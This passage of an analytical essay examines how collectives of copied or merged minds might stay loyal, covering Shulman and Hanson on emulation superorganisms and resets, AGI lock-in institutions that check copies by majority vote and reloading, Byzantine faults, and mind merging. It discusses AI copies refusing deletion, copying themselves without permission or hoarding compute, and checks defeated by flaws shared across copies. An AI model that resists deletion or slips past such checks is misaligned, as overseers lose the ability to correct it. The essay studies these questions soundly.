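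Hamilton's rule predicts which traits will spread over generations. It does not imply that two new copies would want to help each other. Identical twins also have a relatedness of about 1, yet each usually wants to go on living for their own sake. An uploaded person would keep emotions that evolved among relatives who were mostly not clones. The rule therefore supports Shulman's claim about what would win after long competition between lineages of copies, but it gives less reason to expect self-sacrifice from the first uploads.

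Even the cells of a body do not stay perfectly related. Yoshida (2026), in *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development*, reports about 2.4 to 3.8 new mutations per cell at the earliest cell division and 0.7 to 1.2 at later ones. Nerve cells, which do not divide, still gain about 17 a year. Howe and colleagues point out that at a newly mutated gene, a cell's relatedness to its neighbours is zero, however similar their other genes are. If the mutation makes the cell multiply faster while harming the body, natural selection among the cells favours it, which can lead to cancer.

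In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation: limiting multiplication, dying when required, doing specialised work, sharing resources and maintaining the surroundings. They found cancer or similar growths in many separate branches of multicellular life. A member of a digital collective could cheat in much the same ways by copying itself without permission, refusing deletion, neglecting its task or hoarding computing time. Members may also change faster than cells do, because copies of a digital mind inherit everything it has learned. The effects of a single bitter experience could therefore pass to all later copies, much as a mutation passes to a cell's descendants.

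Bodies therefore combine relatedness with policing. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, distinguishes controls inside the cell, such as genes that stop a damaged cell from dividing or kill it, from controls outside it, such as the immune system and tissue structure. Honeybee workers, which are less closely related than the cells of a body, remove eggs that other workers lay. In a superorganism, Shulman's tests and direct observation of emulation software would serve as policing.

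The comparison probably understates the danger from a digital defector. A cancer cannot plan, and it normally dies with its host, so it cannot keep adapting over many generations. Transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams are exceptions. They spread from one animal to another, and some have adapted to avoid their hosts' defences. A copy that escaped to an outside computer would resemble these cancers, but it could also plan.

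Many multicellular organisms also reset, because each new one grows from a single cell. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, used a fungus to test how much this matters. They grew 16 lines for 31 rounds, starting each round from single-celled spores. Young colonies could fuse into one body in eight of the lines, while a mutation prevented fusion in the other eight. The lines that could not fuse produced as many spores at the end as at the start. Spore production fell in all eight fusing lines, to about a third of its original level on average. Cheats had appeared in these lines that contributed little to the shared body but outcompeted the cooperators they fused with.

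Restarting from single cells thus worked only when each new colony had to live on its own output, so that a colony of cheats did badly. *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms* (Brockhurst, 2007) reports a related experiment with bacteria, in which cheats were more frequent when more cells survived each disturbance to restart the population.

Shulman's reset should work better than the biological one as long as the saved state stays the same, because returning to the original discards every change since the save, whereas a new organism inherits any mutation in its founding cell. But a superorganism that updates its template loses this advantage. Howe and colleagues describe mutations that help sperm-producing stem cells multiply in ageing men. These mutations become over-represented in the men's sperm, although they cause developmental disorders in the children who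 inherit them. Similarly, a copy might become the next template because it was good at passing tests, and all its successors would then inherit whatever fault had helped it pass.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in October 2011, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that creatures with shared values coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and argued that the disadvantages of sharing values could outweigh the benefits.

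Resetting copies to a saved state does not answer Hanson's objection that copies with matching values can still coordinate poorly. Resets could even make coordination harder, because a copy deleted every evening cannot remember what it agreed with its colleagues, so the collective has to keep its plans in written records. However, managers who have given the same saved state thousands of similar instructions would learn exactly how to direct it.

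Hanson also doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. He took Shulman to be picturing values as a small file that a large system could easily store in each of its parts. In a real mind, values may depend on knowledge, habits and skills. As parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. The reset largely avoids this problem because restoring a whole mind also restores its values, so nobody has to locate them.

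When a copy sacrifices itself, everything it has learned is lost, a point Hanson also pressed. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If every worker must come from a single original, the collective has to use the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Shulman's method of saving a copy after training answers part of this objection. A superorganism could keep a saved surgeon and a saved engineer and make fresh copies of each. But if each had trained for five subjective years, they would have ten years of separate experience between them, and daily resets would stop that gap from growing but not close it. A superorganism with a thousand trades would have a thousand different saved minds and would need to test the loyalty of each. Their skills would also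 go out of date in a fast-growing economy, and retraining them would risk further drift. Hanson conceded in an addendum that all the workers in one range of tasks might be copies of a single highly trained emulation and would coordinate somewhat better as a result, but he saw no reason to expect this of much larger groups.

Hanson also suspected that making minds even more loyal would weaken other traits, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. Resets would not solve this problem. The founders might find an original who was both devoted and quick-witted, but selecting for devotion would leave them fewer candidates.

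Hanson objected on economic grounds that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains at low cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and have lost their place to more efficient farmers, without belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. This would select for minds that accepted such terms peacefully, but far less strongly than a superorganism would need. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would cost little more.

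Hanson and Shulman are closer on ordinary work than this dispute suggests. Hanson later forecast that most work would be done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they lose the chance to learn from their work. He expects emulations to see a spur's end as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. Emulations would need to be calm about ending to work this way, but they would not need to be devoted to a group.

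It is uncertain whether copies would keep that attitude when they were about to be ended. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes ending them as a huge potential source of conflict, because each would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. It also acknowledges that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little scope to rebel. A contract signed by the original gives the copy no new reason to comply at the end, so someone must enforce it. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for routine labour in a society with working courts. It is weaker for wars, treaties and the policing of the police, where no court may be available, and Shulman had stressed that superorganisms are valuable where legal methods fail. A society could use contracts for most of its members and resets for the few who enforce them.

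Hanson's last objection was historical. Values match closely within one brain, less within a family, and still less within a species. Teams and firms share more values than nations do. Hanson inferred that even if emulations made it easier to share values, the groups that shared them would become only somewhat larger. The reset weakens this inference, since human groups come to disagree partly because each new member grows up separately and then keeps changing. The billionth fresh copy has the same values as the first, just as the second does. But the historical pattern is still relevant to coordination and specialists, because larger groups need more of both.

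### Clans as factions

Hanson also forecasts large groups of copies that trust one another, but his groups live alongside others in the same cities and firms. In *The Age of Em*, the clan is the usual unit for finance, legal liability, politics, wage bargaining and shopping. The most common clans go by a single name, such as "John". These clans know one another very well and discriminate against less common ones.

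A clan that bargains as a unit would overcome Olson's problem of collective action and the difficulty of joining forces, which Madison relied on to restrain factions. A city of a trillion emulations might then contain only about a thousand parties that mattered, few enough to know one another and form coalitions quickly.

A clan could also do harm outside politics by favouring its own members. Hanson expects this to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and to require strong policies to suppress it. He is particularly worried about professional experts. If an auditor might be a copy of the person under investigation, or owe that person's clan a favour, outsiders have less reason to believe the audit. Hanson therefore expects emulations to rely less on such experts. Clans and firms could build some trust if clans had reputations to protect and bought shares in the firms that employed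 them.

Human societies offer a partial precedent. In his blog post *Beware Extended Family*, Hanson collected research on extended families, which in most farming cultures organised production, marriage, war, law and insurance. People trusted their own clan and felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. He quoted work by Alesina and Giuliano linking strong family ties to better health and greater happiness, but also to lower general trust and less political participation. In a trust game played by a representative sample of British people, those with strong family ties trusted strangers less. Enke's *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* describes a similar belief, that people in societies with tight kinship cooperate within cohesive groups and distrust outsiders. These findings are mostly correlations, and weak states may cause strong families as well as result from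 them. Still, they fit Hanson's conclusion that strong families tend to benefit their members and harm the wider society.

Hanson later argued that societies of emulations would respond to clans as industrial societies have. Industry needed people to move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, so industrial societies gave up much of the cooperation that clans had provided. Emulations would have even stronger reasons to cooperate with their copies, which would also give firms and cities more reason to be wary. He expects these firms and cities to watch for nepotism and avoid depending heavily on any one clan of copies.

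Wariness may not be enough if the clans are already powerful. Hanson quotes a thesis from *The Rule of the Clan* that clans inevitably rule where there is no strong central state. To restrain its clans, a city would need officials from outside them, but in Hanson's forecast the leading clans supply most of the labour. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, because a ruler could run faster than the citizens and put its own spurs in the most trusted posts. This would restrain the other clans by giving the ruler's clan control of the state.

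Mixing clans may also weaken self-sacrifice. Different clones of aphids that share a plant can compete for food and space. Such mixing can hinder the evolution of self-sacrificing soldiers, according to *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition in the pea aphid*. A soldier that defends a mixed colony also protects its clone's competitors. A clan in a mixed city would have a similar reason to let its members sacrifice themselves only for the clan.

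Hanson does foresee loyalties between members of different clans. He expects most emulations to feel secure in their clan and to put more of their energy into identifying with their job and team. Employers would often copy whole teams, whose members would come from several clans, socialise mainly with each other and end or retire at the same time. Such a team would give a John close friends who are not Johns, which should make it harder to turn one clan against another. But newly copied teams would quickly form distinct cultures, so two copies of the same team could come to see each other as outsiders.

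Speed would divide emulations more sharply. Running faster costs more, and Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes about eight times apart. Faster emulations would have higher status, and cities might separate into regions by speed. In a dispute between neighbouring classes, the faster side would have eight days to prepare for every day the slower side had, and 64 if the classes were two steps apart. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed would be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Weighting would also give faster emulations a majority of votes wherever they did most of the thinking.

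Hanson expects emulations' individual wages to be more equal than people's are today, but their speeds and lifespans to be much less equal, and owners who never die could keep accumulating property. Rich clans could oppose poor ones, and large clans could oppose small ones. Hanson also lists divisions by age and region, between physical and virtual work, and between those who remember the human era and those who do not. He expects poverty to make war more likely and the greater age of most emulations to make it less likely. He also expects large cities to lead to fewer small wars and more big ones.

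Many of these divisions could arise within clans as well as between them. A fast, wealthy John and a slow, retired John have the same ancestor, but they may want different voting rules and taxes. Hanson briefly considers clans fragmenting as a variation on his main forecast. Fragmentation would weaken the clans' hold on politics but leave the city with many more parties to reconcile.

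## An institution run by copies of one AI

In Hanson's city of emulations, many clans compete for power, and any of them may break up as its members diverge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, instead imagined an institution with uncontested military and economic power, in which AI systems that share its goals do all the essential work. The goals could be almost anything, such as keeping government democratic, banning certain weapons or making sure that people revere a particular religion. They assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argued that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They called the result lock-in, because once the institution exists, far fewer long-run futures remain likely.

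The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, summarised the design in four steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Finally, it periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the AGIs in use, which change as they learn, still have their original goals.

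### Why states have fallen

No state has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden and colleagues listed four reasons for this, and argued that past failures are weak evidence about an institution without the same weaknesses.

The first is foreign intervention. Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century, and defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also unsettle a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Copying an AI prevents neither problem. Eliminating outsiders would, but that requires a world government or something equally extensive, and Finnveden and colleagues claimed only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in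 "most important century"*, thought competition between societies was the source of change that technology was least likely to remove. It might still end if the first society to automate research gained a lead worth several centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

Ageing and death are the second source. A dead ruler's successor may want something different, and each new generation of voters brings new views. An AI need not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. It is unclear how much stability this would add. Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without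 ageing. Hanson made a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias reply to an earlier book by MacAskill. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software also changes and decays even though it cannot die.

Third, new technologies and ways of organising society can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues expected this source of change to disappear once civilisation has invented every major technology. Even before then, an invention could overturn a dominant institution only if some rival was already nearly as strong. They also thought AI officials would need no supporting ideology. A monarchy may last longer if its subjects believe that God chose the king, and new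 ideas can weaken that belief, whereas an AI could have the monarchy's survival as its goal. But some goals would still conflict. Suppose an institution wants to keep power, obey its human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution must give up one of these goals.

The last source is internal rebellion. A rebellion can succeed if the army or police turn on the government or stand aside, or if the rebels are strong enough to defeat them. Loyal AI soldiers would prevent the first kind, and overwhelming force would prevent the second. Finnveden and colleagues calculated that the institution could afford to have an AI watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. They thought much less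 surveillance would probably be enough. They also thought people might still be able to change the system by voting if its goals allowed this.

Officials are more likely to be loyal if they have an impersonal goal, such as enforcing a constitution, than if they are copies of a ruler. MacAskill imagined Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thought such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. But if Stalin wanted power for himself, each copy would want to be the one in charge, and each would remember how Stalin dealt with rivals.

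### Majority votes among copies

Officials' values may drift even if their goals are impersonal, and having many copies should help most with this problem. Computers can protect data by storing it several times and correcting any version that differs from the majority. Finnveden and colleagues proposed treating random value drift similarly, by having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and following the majority.

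Suppose three copies interpret the constitution by majority vote, and each independently has a 1% chance of drifting from its original values in a given period. In the worst case, all drifted copies favour the same wrong answer, so the majority is wrong whenever at least two have drifted. The chance that exactly two drift is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0297%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0001%. The total is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single copy. With five copies, at least three must drift, and the risk falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies reduces the risk roughly thirtyfold.

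Majority voting among copies works only if the copies also repair one another. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of drifting per period, and the majority restores any drifted copy at the end of each period, the chance that the majority goes wrong at some point in 100 periods is about 3%. Without repair, each copy has a 63% chance of having drifted by the end, and the majority is then wrong with a probability of about 70%, which is worse than relying on a single copy.

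A shared cause, such as a flawed update or a persuasive but false argument, could also corrupt all three copies at once. If this has a probability of 0.1% per period, the total risk rises to about 0.13%. Using five copies reduces the total to 0.101%, but no number of copies can reduce it below 0.1%. Over 1,000 periods, the shared cause has a 63% chance of occurring at least once. If one copy escapes the corruption, repair does harm, because the corrupted majority will "correct" that copy to match themselves.

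Finnveden and colleagues recognised that error correction depends on errors being independent. They thought this a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer, so they proposed storing copies far apart. Separating the copies does not help if they all have the same flaw in their reasoning.

Human programmers share flaws too, even when they work separately. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. In a million tests, six programs never failed and the others were each right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about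 ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together in two tests. Four students had made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covered only one application. Still, their students differed considerably in education and experience, whereas copies of one mind share all their early experience, so they probably share more misconceptions than the students did. Voting among separately written programs was long too expensive for most uses, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. If one model writes every version, the versions are even less likely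 to fail independently, because similar models often make the same mistakes.

The size of the shared risk would be hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent where failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that copies fail together in fewer than one decision in a million, the institution would need about three million realistic trials without a joint failure. It could run that many in simulation, but it could not include situations that nobody had thought of.

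### Copies that send conflicting messages

A vote also fails if members receive different versions of it. For example, a drifted copy could tell one colleague that it votes yes and another that it votes no. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this kind of fault using a story about generals who surround a city and must agree whether to attack, although some may be traitors.

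Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second says he was told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. A loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

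A third lieutenant solves this problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports form the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants compare the same set of orders and reach the same decision. In general, Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors, so fewer than a third can be traitors. A court of 100 copies could tolerate at most 33 faulty members.

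This result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices if a message is missing. It also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, but it allows traitors to do anything, including conspire. The one-third limit disappears if members can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, because a commander who gives conflicting orders then leaves his signature on both. A copied mind may contain the original's secret signing key, so each copy would need a new key that the others could not read.

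The procedure ensures that loyal members act on the same information, but not that the information is correct. As Lamport and colleagues pointed out, if a faulty sensor supplies meaningless data, the members will all use the same meaningless data. The procedure also works only while the number of faulty members stays below the limit, and a flaw shared by all the copies would exceed that limit by making every member faulty. Such copies might agree without difficulty on the wrong thing.

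### Learning without changing values

If an AI stored its values separately from everything else it knew, the institution could protect them like any other file. Finnveden and colleagues, like Hanson, doubted that the institution could count on this separation. Without it, an AI's values might change whenever it learned something new. Shulman's resets do not fully solve the problem for a judge, who must learn about a case to decide it. If the world has changed a great deal, even a fresh copy will have a lot to learn.

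The institution could limit the damage by giving the most authority to the systems that have changed least. Copies with little experience would supervise and repeatedly test those that had learned more. They might not understand everything an experienced copy did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. Finnveden and colleagues also thought that an institution with complex goals would probably do better to interpret them centrally, while its other members tried to do what the interpreters wanted. If every department kept its own version of the goals, the versions might diverge and the departments might come into conflict like factions. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, so they suggested having several, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted.

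MacAskill compared reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of leaving this to the Supreme Court. The ghosts might find this difficult, since the two men disagreed about the Constitution when they were alive. Hamilton proposed a national bank in December 1790, and Madison told Congress in February 1791 that the Constitution did not permit one. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second national bank, having concluded that long public acceptance had settled the question. A copy of Madison saved in 1791 would probably have forbidden what the living Madison approved. An institution that consulted both the copy and the living man would have to decide whether his views had drifted or he had learned something.

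Finnveden and colleagues proposed several ways to tell the difference. A new judgement is suspect if it plainly contradicts the original values, or if a less-informed copy, after reading a faithful summary of the reasoning, is confident that the judgement breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. It is also suspect if it depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments. The institution could detect this by briefing many fresh copies in different ways and comparing their verdicts. The summary test is less reliable because, as the researchers acknowledged, leaving out crucial facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggested strictly defining what counts as faithful, or letting the less-informed copy object only when it is very sure.

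All these tests could miss a flaw that the checker shares. Wei Dai, commenting on the online version of Finnveden and colleagues' paper, imagined a civilisation whose locked-in aim is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness in reasoning that is widespread among the AIs. The civilisation then starts producing something other than pleasure, although no one's values have changed. The original would not prevent this, because it has the same weakness and would also be convinced.

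Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AIs review the arguments. Reviewers who are not copies might well find the flaw, but they might also have different values. The institution would therefore accept some risk of faction in exchange for protection against shared error, and it would need a rule for deciding whose objections count.

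An institution that wanted most of all to avoid drift could instead refuse to consider any argument that made its copies disagree, or stop all work in philosophy and even technology. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that this could preserve even values that would prove incoherent on reflection. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably blocked all reasoning that might exploit a flaw. Stopping technological development too early would also leave the institution unable to escape when the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

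Finnveden and colleagues thought it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they had no argument that ruled out every source of drift. They were most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate completely could achieve it. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they also thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

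### Whether anyone would build it, and whether they should

These are judgements about what is feasible. Whether anyone will build such an institution depends on politics, and Finnveden and colleagues expected that getting powerful groups to agree would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. They also gave reasons why it might happen anyway. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. Human leaders might also need much more stable institutions to survive the faster wars and revolutions that Bostrom and Shulman warned of. Once they had these institutions, making them even more stable might cost little.

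MacAskill thought that leaders could build up lock-in gradually. A world government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He thought it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes would have such lasting effects. Hanson was more doubtful. He thought that immortal beings might go on competing with each other, and that MacAskill's prediction depended on one AI rapidly overtaking everyone else. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill replied in effect that lock-in doesn't require a single AI to do this. A country with a small lead could pull far ahead if AI development kept accelerating, and even without one dominant power, countries could lock in their own constitutions or bind one another with treaties that AGIs enforce.

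Such an institution could be feasible and still be terrible. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some stability might be necessary to protect human rights or to keep bad values from being locked in later. They thought it might be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses about what is good could make mistakes permanent before anyone noticed them. The proposals in Forethought's *Better Futures* include explicitly temporary commitments. Hanson worried that any central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection could also end it and impose its own values.

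The AIs that run the institution may also matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that resetting human minds often, or putting them through some of the proposed tests, would be a severe ethical problem. If AIs can be harmed in similar ways, the methods that keep the institution stable might be a moral catastrophe, even if its constitution were good.

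## Minds that merge or share their thoughts

Finnveden and colleagues wanted an institution's AIs to stay separate so that they could check one another. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) instead considered joining separate minds into one. They imagined connecting two or more brains, or software models of brains, as closely as the parts of a single brain are connected. Eventually, each of the original minds could consciously recall whatever the others could. This might seem to end factions, since factions can form only if a group's members can side against one another.

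### How minds might join

Minds could merge to different degrees. In the lightest form, they would exchange information only occasionally. One mind could also receive a copy of another's memories while keeping its own way of thinking. In the fullest form, the minds would share both their knowledge and their thought processes. A merged mind might have a single stream of conscious thought or several parallel streams that draw on the same memory.

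The simplest way to merge minds would be to connect two living brains directly. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola estimated that merging two brains would take at least millions of connections, and they expected the result to be one mind with one focus of attention.

They preferred to connect minds through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with the natural parts as smoothly as those parts work together. The brain and the exocortex would have to learn to interpret each other's signals, probably over months or years. After that, two people whose exocortices used a standard interface could link them immediately, much as strangers who speak the same language can start talking. An exocortex might also support several trains of thought without letting them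 interfere with each other. As the brain aged, the exocortex could take over its work until the person existed only as an upload.

If the minds were already uploaded, joining them would be a software problem. Connecting a neuron in one emulated brain to a neuron in another might be no different from connecting two neurons in the same brain.

Existing technology is far from any of this. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which two people watched a game like Tetris while a computer read from their brain signals whether they wanted to rotate a block. Magnetic pulses passed their answers to the brain of a third person, who could not see the screen and made the final decision. The three people communicated through a few yes-or-no messages, but their minds did not merge.

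### Reasons to merge and reasons to refuse

Merging could solve Olson's problem of collective action, in which members of a group hold back because they have aims of their own. Sotala and Valpola suggested that merging could make individual and collective aims the same. Merged minds would also know what the others were doing, so they would not duplicate work. They could combine knowledge in ways that conversation does not allow. For example, an economist may miss a connection with physics because noticing it takes deep knowledge of both subjects, and a physicist would not know that it was worth mentioning. A merged mind with both kinds of knowledge could notice it.

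Minds with different aims might merge as a kind of treaty. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could join one devoted to Sweden's, and the merged mind would pursue both. Neither side could betray the other afterwards, because neither would exist separately.

In a 2009 mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Sotala argued that copies of the same mind would find merging easiest, because a method that worked for two of them would work for all of them, and because they could trust each other as much as they trusted themselves. That trust is doubtful if the original had self-regarding values. New copies would also gain little from merging, since they know the same things. By the time two copies have learned enough different things to make merging worthwhile, their values may have diverged enough to make it risky.

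Other minds might refuse because they want to preserve their identity or keep secrets, including secrets others have entrusted to them. They might also fear sabotage, since an enemy could create a mind with false information or hidden aims and send it to join a rival group. Minds can also be mistaken about how much they have in common. Sotala and Valpola imagined two that merge to promote communism, then discover on further study that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. They may then want to separate.

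Competition could favour merging despite these objections, much as Shulman expected it to favour superorganisms. If merged minds worked even slightly better than separate ones, minds that did not care about preserving their identity could come to outnumber those that did. Sotala and Valpola compared such minds to bacteria, which take useful genes from one another without needing to protect a genetic identity. But this argument assumes that merged minds would be productive, and nobody knows whether they would even be sane. Nor does it show that the minds that multiplied would be better off.

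### Sharing knowledge, values and control

Minds can share information, values or control, and they can share any one of these without the others. Two chess players see the same board, but each wants to win. Sotala and Valpola imagined merged minds that had traded or stolen almost all of one another's memories and differed only in their ultimate goals. Such minds would understand each other very well, but their shared memories would not reduce the conflict between their goals.

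Two copies of an altruist running on disconnected computers have the same values but no shared information or control. They want the same outcome but may still get in each other's way, as Anthropic's game-building agents did.

An experiment with monkeys, described by Lyreskog and colleagues, comes close to unified control without shared knowledge or purpose. A brain interface let three monkeys steer a marker in three dimensions, but each monkey controlled only two of the dimensions. All three received a treat when the marker reached its target. No monkey could reach the target alone, and none knew that the others existed. They acted as a unit although each was only trying to get its own treat. Lyreskog and colleagues used the case to criticise theories on which a group acts together only if its members intend to. They also pointed out that in a network of a thousand minds, a handful might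 receive all the data while the rest only supplied it. Control of such a network could be unified because a few members ruled the others.

Sharing information prevents quarrels caused by ignorance, but it does not settle conflicts of interest. Shared impersonal values can settle those conflicts, though members may still disagree about methods. Unified control keeps a dissatisfied group from acting separately, even if its members still want to.

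### Whether one mind can contain rivals

Evidence about divided control comes from people whose corpus callosum was cut to treat severe epilepsy. Each half of the brain receives visual input from the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, while the left half usually controls speech. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a typical result. If the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the words into "hotdog".

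Sometimes the two halves appear to conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know which clothes they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. They regard the hand as misbehaving and do not report a second personality.

Such conflicts are not typical. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret the evidence, reports that perception is largely divided after the surgery but control of action often remains unified. In many tests, patients respond equally well with either hand or in speech, wherever the object appears. They behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. Deeper connections that the surgeons left intact may help explain this unity, and so may the partial control that each half of the brain has over both arms. The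 halves may also pass each other cues through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

The reviewers agreed that the evidence cannot yet show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject, with a single point of view to which all the experiences belong, or two. This weakens part of Sotala and Valpola's case. They described merging as split-brain surgery in reverse and took it as established that the surgery produces two conscious minds. If it is not clear that the surgery creates a second subject, connecting two brains may not combine their subjects into one.

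A collective's stability depends more on how its parts behave than on how many subjects it contains. Split-brain patients show that centres of control with different information can run one life together, usually without fighting. But the two halves of a brain share a past, a body and a future, so they have little reason to become rivals, whereas merged strangers would have more. Even a lifelong physical connection does not make two people alike. The conjoined twins Chang and Eng Bunker had very different personalities, as Danaher and Petersen mention in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020).

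A small connection may be enough to coordinate behaviour. Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a fourth who still had about a centimetre of it. They expected the fourth patient to combine only visual information between the two halves of his brain, but he combined information in every task they tried, including those involving touch and language. However, he was a single patient, and his brain had worked as a whole for 22 years before the operation and had almost six years to adapt after it. Two brains that had never been connected would not have this history.

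Rivalry could also take a subtler form in a fully merged mind. Sotala and Valpola relied on a theory of attention in which interpretations compete within each area of the brain, and areas reinforce one another until one interpretation prevails. If a merged mind chose its goals in a similar way, preferences that reinforced each other could win repeatedly, much like a faction. The losing preferences would remain, as they do in people who feel torn.

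Parts of a merged mind might be able to separate and live as independent minds, which an ordinary person's conflicting impulses cannot do. Sotala and Valpola did not know whether merged minds could separate again, or whether after some point they could no longer do so without serious damage. If they could separate, an internal dispute could split the merged mind into opposing minds that knew each other's secrets. Merging would therefore end factions only if it also reconciled their conflicting values.

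### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A collective that acts as one has to combine its members' judgements into a single set. Majority voting is an obvious method, but *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) explains how it can produce a contradiction even if every member is consistent. In the paper's example, three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed (P) and whether the defendant broke it (Q). The defendant is liable only if both are true.

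| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In this example of the discursive dilemma, the court accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q", because different majorities accept P and Q and only one judge belongs to both.

Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all of the following: allow members any consistent combination of views, count members equally, decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always give a complete and consistent result. A group must give up at least one of these. It could let one member decide everything, accept only what is unanimous and leave many questions open, or vote on P and Q and deduce the rest. The last option would make the defendant liable even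 though two of the three judges disagree.

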